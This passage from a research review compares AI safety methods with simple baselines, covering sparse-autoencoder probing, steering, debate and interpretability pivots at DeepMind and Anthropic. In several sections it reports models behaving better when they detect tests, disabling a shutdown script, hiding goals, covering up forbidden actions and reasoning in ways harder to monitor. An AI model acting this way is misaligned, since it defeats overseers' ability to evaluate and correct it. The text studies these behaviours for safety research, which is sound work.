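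This measure can compare SAEs with one another, but not with simpler tools that reconstruct nothing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight SAE designs published between 4 October 2023 and 19 December 2024. Researchers could show progress by beating the previous design on reconstruction, without asking whether any SAE was more useful than an older technique. SAE papers often left out the older methods altogether, whereas papers on search and film recommendation had compared new methods with poor versions of old ones.

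Good reconstruction was also poor evidence that an SAE had found the right features. Korznikov and co-authors generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four SAE designs with the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common, which is a drawback if the concepts that matter for safety are rare.

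### What an SAE adds to a toolkit

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on probing because people use it in practice and because SAEs could plausibly improve it. An ordinary probe uses thousands of activation values and can pick up accidental patterns. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features might be less prone to this, especially when the training data are scarce or unreliable.

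They collected 113 data sets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activations for its last token (word or word fragment) from the layer where ordinary probes did best. The baselines were five kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and a small neural network, each with ten candidate settings. For the SAE probes, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a logistic regression on those. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

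They call their design the "quiver of arrows". For each data set, they picked the ordinary method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. The change in the test score measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. If they had picked the method with the best test score instead, adding almost any method would have seemed to help, because of the winner's curse.

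With plenty of clean data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected no gain here, because an SAE loses some information, but they had hoped for one under four harder conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
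| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts altered, for example by translation (eight data sets) | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

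An SAE feature can be narrower than its label. For example, a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

Kantamneni and his co-authors acknowledge that a better SAE probe might still beat ordinary probes. They cite another 2025 study in which SAE probes with several refinements, including the use of every token in a text, did so on safety-related data, but the ordinary probes in that study used only one token. Kantamneni's team thinks researchers should put equal effort into the baselines.

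They also checked whether SAEs were improving. Across the eight designs, newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of new designs had produced better reconstructions without clearly making the features more useful for probing.

### Three advantages that disappeared

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, the team says it was repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once it built a strong baseline or chose between methods properly.

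The first promising result was on very noisy data sets, where SAE probes seemed to win. But the team had been picking the method with the highest test score. When they chose by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method would be better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

The second was in finding faults in data. In one data set, the task was to tell whether a person or a chatbot had written a text, and an SAE feature that responded mainly to punctuation predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.82. This led the team to notice that the chatbot's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They thought that only an SAE could have revealed this. But when they ran the ordinary probe over a large collection of unrelated text, as Nanda, the senior author, had suggested, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

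The third concerned the use of whole texts. The original probes used only the last token, and SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of the data sets. When the team gave the SAE probe each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, its win rate rose to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. The team then added an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, and allowed both the SAE probes and the baselines to use either the last token or the whole text. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. These comparisons used a random sample of 60 data sets, so the fall represents only a handful of them.

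The third result may also explain an earlier finding in favour of SAEs. In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one data set. They had given the probes the highest value that each SAE feature or raw activation reached across the text. This suits SAE features, because a high value means that a concept is present, but a high value of an individual raw activation has no such meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes did poorly with this input. Treating both methods identically may therefore have weakened the baseline, much as a shared list length did in the recommender studies. Kantamneni's team could not test this explanation because they did not have Anthropic's data, and that data set may instead have been one of the few that suit SAEs.

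The team writes that the pattern was discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!" Researchers rarely state their motives this directly. A team with the same hopes could have stopped after the first round and sincerely reported three advantages for SAEs.

Some of the second result survived. The team found it much easier to spot faults with SAEs, because public tools already exist for browsing labelled features. They also think their baseline would miss a misleading pattern that was only the second or third most important in the data. On a well-known grammar data set, one SAE feature kept flagging errors in sentences that were labelled as correct, and many of those sentences did contain errors. Logistic regression also found such sentences, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the examples that a panel of three language models judged to be mislabelled.

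### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on one safety task in more depth in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (March 2025). They trained probes to recognise harmful user requests, whether or not the model complied.

Their training set had 4,046 examples from a public collection of harmful requests and another of harmless ones. To make the task harder, they disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They also placed alarming text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in that text. They tested the probes on a further 3,850 examples, with requests from other collections and with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training set.

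A linear probe on the full activations scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe on the single best SAE feature fit the training data poorly. With about 20 features, SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues had expected SAE probes to generalize better, because they thought a probe with few features would rely on the essential concepts and ignore accidental ones.

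They suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. They also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction, using all the features, instead of on the original activations. With the original SAE, these probes lost only 0.002 on familiar test data but 0.048 on unfamiliar data, because the SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered on the familiar data.

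Two aspects of the test put SAEs at a disadvantage. First, the linear probe was nearly perfect, so an SAE probe could tie with it but not meaningfully beat it. Smith and colleagues would have found even a near-tie encouraging, but the SAE probes fell short of that. Second, the SAEs had helped the team clean the data. An SAE feature that responded to question marks led them to notice that only the harmless collection contained questions, and they removed this and other accidental differences before the final test. Without that cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned those differences and done worse on unfamiliar data.

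### Would a perfect SAE win?

The most basic objection is that probing may be the wrong test. Marks argues that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable features, probes on a few of those features might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. If "harmful intent", as the people labelling the data understand it, combines a hundred of the model's own concepts, a perfect SAE would have a feature for each. A probe limited to 20 features would still miss most of them, while a linear probe could use them all. Smith and colleagues independently reached a similar doubt and say they are no longer sure that probes on even an optimal SAE should do better than ordinary ones.

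Nanda, a co-author of both probing studies, replied that if the argument for SAEs is that they are useful, they should do well on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a result slightly below the linear probe's, but a large gap suggests to him that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. He leaves open whether the SAE is at fault or the model lacks those concepts. His reply is convincing about the usefulness of SAEs for this task, but it does not show that they describe the model wrongly, which was Marks's point.

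Marks would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the features to keep some and discard others. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using language models instead of people. One model described eight features for each of three tasks on which the SAE probe had performed badly on shifted data, and another ranked them by relevance. Dropping the less relevant features raised the AUC on two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the shift had lowered it by much more. This is only a weak test of Marks's proposal, because it covered three tasks and used automatic descriptions.

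Marks also describes a task where he thinks SAEs have a real advantage. If someone discovers that a classifier guesses a person's profession partly from gender, they can switch off the SAE features related to gender without collecting examples labelled by gender. But here too a simple baseline, deleting gendered words from the text, later turned out to work well, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed.

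A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected to the use of one layer for all 113 data sets. A concept may be easy to read at one layer but not at another. At the wrong layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues, while an SAE probe has only a few features to work with. One respondent called this a fair point but predicted that it would make little difference. Letting every method choose its own layer would test that prediction.

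The same commenter argued that the main purpose of SAEs is to discover concepts nobody knew to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept. The reply conceded that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovery, but added that SAEs are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's concepts and miss the ones people need. It also called for tasks that measure the benefit of discovery. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post suggested the task of predicting what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse a request.

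Probing results from 2026 are broadly similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. The most reliable measure it examined was a version of the probing test from Kantamneni's team, though even that could not reliably distinguish variants of the same design. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat other SAEs on SAEBench's own probing tasks but improved only marginally on the 113 data sets.

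In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), SAE probes and ordinary probes on Gemma-2-2B tied at 92.21% accuracy. A slower method that computes the best combination of features separately for each input, instead of using a trained encoder, reached 92.38%. That gain is about the size of the standard error, so it is at most weak evidence that the encoder limits the SAE probe's accuracy. SAEs showed a clearer benefit in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), where an SAE probe for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was less accurate than an ordinary probe but better at identifying which neurons were responsible.

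### Steering a model

Researchers also use SAE features to control a model, which is called steering. For example, they can make it talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening the corresponding feature while it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering and concept detection on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. A language model rated every steered answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it is low if any one of them is low.

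| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, introduced in *AxBench* | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

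Difference in means, a very simple method, subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAE on both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues were promoting their own new method, but that gave them no reason to favour difference in means or prompting. The linear probe did worse than the SAE at steering, so its advantage was limited to detection.

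The comparison depends heavily on the features' labels. Wu and his co-authors took the concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features, which are often shallow or wrong, and they accept that this partly explains the SAE's poor results. When they used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE usually had a suitable feature under another label. Even then, the SAE only matched a classifier that counts words, and steering did not improve.

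Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal. They labelled SAE features by matching them with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but remained below prompting. They consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting is still the right baseline for practical use, since someone who wants to control a model can write a prompt.

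The claim about LoRA has its own weakness, because Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their new concepts but copied the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which measured it on different concepts. Prompting did clearly better on the new concepts than on the old ones, perhaps because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Their evidence that better labels help SAEs is stronger, because the SAE also closed most of its gap with prompting on how well the answers used the concept.

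*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea that choosing the right features matters. Across 90 trained SAEs, it found only a weak link between how interpretable an SAE's features were and how well they steered the model (a rank correlation of 0.30). Selecting features by how much they changed the model's next-word predictions improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier way of selecting SAE features. Because this comparison is only with another SAE method, it does not show that SAEs beat simpler methods.

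### Baselines made partly of random numbers

Korznikov and his co-authors examined whether the usual tests distinguish a normally trained SAE from one that was prevented from learning properly. They trained SAEs on real activations while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. If the tests measure whether an SAE has found a model's real features, these restricted SAEs should do much worse than normally trained ones.

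| Test | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with SAE features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The small differences are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they appear, because the strongest "random" baseline is only partly random. It lets each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, this leaves room for a lot of learning, since up to 60% of a direction's length can come from training. When the directions were completely fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. These tests can therefore detect a complete failure to learn directions, though not a partial one.

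Probing is the exception. At one level of sparsity, an SAE with completely fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this happens because some of the tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance. This is another form of the winner's curse, because the test selects the best feature for each concept and counts it as something the SAE learned.

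They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The positive findings most in doubt are those that rest on probing scores or readable features without a random baseline.

### Why strong comparisons came late

The first of the eight designs appeared in October 2023. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task, from September and October 2024. In one, SAE features were worse than single neurons at separating geographical facts. In the other, SAEs were less effective than existing methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons from a model. The broader comparisons came between January and March 2025, so SAEs were popular for about 15 months before researchers tested them against strong baselines on many tasks, whereas weak baselines lasted for decades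 in research on search.

Lack of computing power explains little of this delay. Training one SAE took Korznikov and his co-authors about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor, while training a linear probe takes almost no time, so teams that had been training their own SAEs could have run the baseline too. Outsiders had to wait for good public SAEs, and the three large comparisons of early 2025 all relied on a collection that Google released in August 2024.

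The lack of an agreed test is a better explanation. Without a list of a model's true concepts, it was unclear what to compare SAEs on, and Wu and colleagues report that no existing benchmark allowed direct comparisons between steering methods. But this explanation is incomplete, because logistic regression and most of the data sets that Kantamneni's team used already existed.

Competition over reconstruction scores resembles SOTA chasing, except that only SAEs could compete on that measure. Smith and colleagues recommend that future work focus much less on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Steadily improving scores could have made testing SAEs against other methods seem less urgent, though nobody has shown that they did.

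The team's wish for SAEs to win is evidence of bias, but it doesn't show what caused that bias. They may have hoped for a safer way to build AI, for their earlier work to prove useful, or for a more exciting paper. Nanda had co-written the papers on four of the eight designs, so he had a stake in their success, but he still published strong evidence against them. Publishing this evidence also brought some reward. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* appeared at ICML 2025, and the site that hosts the DeepMind post promoted it partly because it reported negative results. Both cases are evidence against the idea that such findings can't be published, at least when they concern a popular method and come from well-known researchers.

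Since then, SAE probes have become one option among several. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests them alongside linear probes, attention probes and a simple method that compares each example with the average of each class.

A comment on Smith and colleagues' post gives some support to the novelty bias explanation. The commenter recalls an early project in 2023 in which subtracting class averages, the method *AxBench* calls difference in means, worked very well for both classification and steering. The finding appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, just as SAEs were attracting attention, and the commenter now thinks it deserved its own paper.

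## Safety teams that must show their own agenda adds value

When a strong baseline beats the method in an ordinary paper, the paper may not be accepted, but the authors can move on to another method. A safety team may have more to lose. Some teams spend years on a research agenda built around a single approach, and hire people and write software for it. If a simple method works just as well, the team has to ask whether the agenda still deserves its money and staff. In the author's-choice model, *V* would then include future budgets and jobs as well as the acceptance of one paper.

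Interpretability is now large enough for this to matter. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, along with "enormous hype". *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time staff work on that agenda alone.

Some researchers also say that they judge whole programmes by such comparisons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's interpretability team explains that it cut back its work on SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to "justify the field's levels of investment". The team expected readers to ask whether it had changed course because it needed to prove its usefulness to Google, and says that it had not and that it has a lot of autonomy.

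None of these researchers says that a team avoided a strong baseline to protect its programme, so this remains an inference. But safety teams also have a reason to find out early if a method is useless, because trusting it could let a dangerous model through.

### Debate and its rivals

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a solution, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. Proponents hope that honest arguments will tend to win because each side can expose the other's errors. Researchers compare debate with two simpler arrangements. In consultancy, a single strong model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. In direct answering, the judge decides alone.

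In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested these arrangements on questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters and the consultant could read the story. The judge could not, but software showed which of their quotations were genuine. Debate and consultancy had the same overall word limit, so debate did not give the judge more to read.

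| What the judge had | Accuracy, language-model judge | Accuracy, human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | about 89% |

The full-story figure for people comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expect the true figure for their questions to be higher.

Debate improved human accuracy by 28 points over direct answering but by only 10 over consultancy. In their abstract, Khan and colleagues compare debate only with direct answering, although they report the consultancy scores in the introduction. Direct answering is the easier baseline to beat because a judge who has not read the story can do little more than guess, so almost any reliable information about it should help.

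Direct answering is a much stronger baseline when the judge can read the same text as the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 acted as debater and consultant, and four models each served as judge. On three of the sets, only the debaters saw an article containing the answer. On five others, which included mathematics and logic, the judge had the same text as the debaters. The table shows how debate compared with direct answering.

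| Judge | Only the debaters saw the article | Everyone saw the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. That leaves one modest gain and one unclear result. If debate made no difference, four independent comparisons would still produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. On the ninth set, which included images, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

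Khan and colleagues had already seen a hint of this. According to Kenton and colleagues, the earlier study included limited tests without a hidden text, in which debate did no better than direct answering. However, the judge in those tests was the same model as the debaters, so the results provide little evidence about a weak judge supervising a strong model.

### A consultant who must argue for the wrong answer

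Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task in both studies. But Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably "a weak baseline to beat", because the experimenters tell the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

This rule can determine whether debate appears to beat consultancy. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half the cases, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead argues for the answer it believes, and is correct as often as Gemini Pro 1.5 was on the text questions without a hidden article (84%), the judge would be right about 77% of the time (0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1). A debate that brought the judge to 70% accuracy would beat the first kind of consultancy by 20 points and lose to the second by 7.

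Kenton and colleagues ran this second version, which they call open consultancy, and compared it with a version of debate in which one debater argues for the answer it would choose. Debate's advantage in accuracy disappeared. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both methods, and the weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

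Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because a judge who always agreed with the strong model would score 84% on those text questions and never catch an error. Judges in debate noticed the strong model's wrong answers much more often than judges in consultancy did, but they were slightly less accurate when the strong model was right. A company that wants correct answers today might therefore prefer consultancy, while someone worried about training a model on its own mistakes has good reason to prefer debate.

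The 50/50 rule is meant to imitate the worst case of training a model on human ratings, in which the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Khan and colleagues took the rule from earlier work by Michael and co-authors rather than inventing a weak opponent for their own paper. But a win over this consultant does not prove that debate beats asking one model for advice.

Some evidence for debate does not depend on the choice of baseline. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. This matters because training on a judge's decisions would push a model to be persuasive. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges made better judgements when debaters were stronger, but the effect was small.

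They remained optimistic about debate for two reasons. They had not trained the debaters to win, although such training is the main purpose of the proposal. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates, and they suggest training the judges for that task. Training the judges would be a fair correction if ordinary training does favour direct answering, but otherwise it would tune only one side of the comparison. Either way, the explanation allows researchers to continue the agenda after a disappointing result, and only the further experiments can show whether continuing was justified.

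*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) keeps the qualification about the consultant when it summarises the experiments, saying that judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. It adds that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation much like consultancy. If this is right, a realistic version of consultancy is an important baseline because it is close to normal practice.

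### Semantic search in the auditing game

Auditing games suit SAEs better than probing does. In an auditing game, investigators try to discover what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. An SAE might reveal the goal through features that nobody had thought to search for.

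Marks and his colleagues reported in their own paper that semantic search of the training data was a good baseline. Semantic search finds texts by meaning, even when they don't contain the words of the query, and it needs no access to the model's internal activity.

In a later exchange about SAEs, Marks described two ways to read such a result. One is that the task was less impressive than it looked, so success on it is weaker evidence of the value of SAEs. The other is that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than researchers thought, which makes the whole field less important.

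Marks thinks the semantic search result almost entirely supports the second reading, because it shows that people can understand training data better than he had realised without looking inside the model. He reads the punctuation case from the SAE probing work differently. An ordinary probe found the same misleading pattern as an SAE, and he considers such a probe arguably an interpretability method, so the credit mostly moves from one branch of interpretability to another. But he counts a probe used only to classify texts as a baseline from outside interpretability.

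Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind note that a small fraction of the documents in the investigators' data set were obviously suspicious, so some solutions to the game amounted to "a fancy semantic search". They doubt that this would work on a real case. If they are right, the baseline was strong partly because of how the game was built. But the suspicious documents may also have made the game easier for people using SAEs, so removing them would not necessarily put SAEs ahead.

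Marks accepted the result without giving up on interpretability. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He sees more value in using it to control a model's thinking when nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted part. For example, a model may tell people what it believes or what it thinks they believe, and its answers look the same in both cases whenever people are right. Someone replied that a team could often create the missing data with as much effort as it puts into interpretability.

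Another participant thought simple methods answer many questions about today's models but may fail on future ones. He concluded researchers should try strong baselines on every new project and get excited only when interpretability solves something those baselines can't.

### DeepMind puts the simplest method first

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind turned much the same advice into a working rule they call method minimalism. Researchers first try the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, steering the model, training a probe or reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers. They design something more complicated only after these baselines fail.

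The rule is part of a larger change of direction, in which the team gave up its ambition to fully understand how a neural network works. It now starts from a safety goal and chooses a "proxy task", a test on current models that should indicate progress towards that goal.

Its experience with SAEs was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how well the SAEs reconstructed a model's activations. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. One popular version of the score also used a weak baseline, setting the activations to zero, which a commenter on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) noted produces misleadingly large numbers.

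The team learned more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks. The SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but for known concepts they did worse than what Nanda calls "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes".

Nanda and colleagues use work by Anthropic as their main example. In safety tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations while it ran. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although Nanda's DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would have predicted SAEs would help.

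The team acknowledges that the subtraction might have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but doubts that this happened.

In the team's own example, the simplest method was enough. A model had to solve maths problems in a computer environment that would shut it down before it finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They did not go on to examine its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation may not cover every model.

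Researchers normally develop a new method first and run the baseline when they already want the new method to win. Under DeepMind's rule of method minimalism, they work on the baseline first, before they have a new method to defend, and if the baseline succeeds, the project is complete rather than spoiled. This should reduce the temptation to leave baselines untuned, but it will not help if researchers try the simple methods halfheartedly to get to the complicated one.

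Nanda and colleagues describe a strong bias among interpretability researchers, themselves included, towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques, and they blame it for poor decisions about which methods to use. This bias is separate from the pressure to show that one's own agenda adds value, because someone with a permanent job and no need for funding could still prefer an elegant method to a dull one that works.

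The team's case for its new approach also lacks a baseline. Nanda and colleagues say the pragmatic approach has already proved more promising. They base this belief on lessons from many projects and support it with projects they chose as clear illustrations, but nobody has compared two similar teams, one pragmatic and one ambitious. The team's reputation now depends on pragmatism, so it again has an agenda to defend.

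### Anthropic's change of direction

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December. The team said it had mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing how models think.

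Lindsey gives reasons for this other than a further defeat by simple baselines. One is that the company increasingly needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour, catch it as it happens and predict the effects of training. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

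The simplest way to monitor a model, reading its answers and written reasoning, also seems to be getting less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, tools that inspect activations will become more valuable because the main alternative will work less well.

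DeepMind's shutdown investigation also relied on reading the model's written reasoning, and its researchers could stop there. Both teams can therefore be right about the models they studied, and researchers will have to rerun comparisons with simple methods as models change. But a team that builds tools for reading activations also benefits from the belief that written reasoning is becoming unreliable. The measurements Lindsey cites support that belief, but they don't show how much better the new tools are at catching problems. That requires comparing the methods on the same cases.

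### Does the useful score drive out understanding?

Critics of the pragmatic approach argue that simple baselines can be the wrong test for research that aims at understanding. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something true about how a model works and one for whether a method improved a chosen measure, such as the rate of deception. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. The post predicts that the second scoreboard will displace the first, because an improved number is easier to recognise as progress.

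The post also calls the competition unequal because managers judge interpretability research, which involves the difficulty of working with activations, against methods that avoid this difficulty. Research then survives if it beats the baseline, regardless of what anyone learned from it. The post's example is a 2026 Anthropic method that trains Claude to describe activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that the descriptions may include things the activations do not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description. The post concludes that the method adds little to understanding and may also fail as a safety tool.

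This criticism is right when someone has to choose a monitoring tool, because they should count the real extra cost of using activations. It is wrong about claims about how a model works. Those should be compared with other explanations, and a black-box classifier does not offer one. Nanda and colleagues partly allow for this. They accept a correct prediction about a model's behaviour as a proxy task, and they ask for comparisons with baselines mainly when the contribution is a method.

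Others object to planning research around expected benefits at all. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would change the world. He thought much AI safety research chases easily recognised intermediate goals, such as persuasive memos for politicians. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. It argues only that the field already does too much undirected research.

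The team's best example, the Sonnet 4.5 work, fits the critics' view rather well. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic carried it out, and Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful during the research. His group of five tends to follow its curiosity until it understands what is going on. Comparing the result with a strong baseline at the end of such a project still protects readers from an inflated claim, without limiting the questions researchers can ask.

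Proxy tasks can also become a new score to chase. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss any model that deceives people strategically. They advise researchers to keep checking whether a task still tracks the real goal. This check depends on judgement, as it did when the field used reconstruction scores.

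Some researchers still aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that this would make it much easier to find out what is really happening in a model, and points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful accounts of a network's parts. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, the main reason for using SAEs. After ordinary changes to the design of an early image model, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

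If Cammarata is right, the neglected baseline was the network's own neurons. He presents this as a working hypothesis. He also works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so he has a stake in good news about the field. Still, his argument shows that research that aims at understanding also needs simple baselines, and that these must be simpler ways of understanding.

Defenders of interpretability sometimes accept practical results as a measure of the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts lists practical gains in response to the charge that the field has produced no major innovations. In one example from 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a state-of-the-art image classifier by using a method for tracing a network's decisions. The list is a fair reply to that charge, but it does not show how often a simpler method would have led to the same improvement.

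### Why these teams published anyway

The teams in these cases reported results that threatened their own agendas, which does not fit a simple account of self-interest well. Kenton and colleagues pointed out the weakness of a baseline that made debate look good. Marks and his colleagues reported a strong rival to their SAE method, and he then chose the interpretation that was worse for his field. DeepMind's team said it had spent much of a year measuring the wrong thing.

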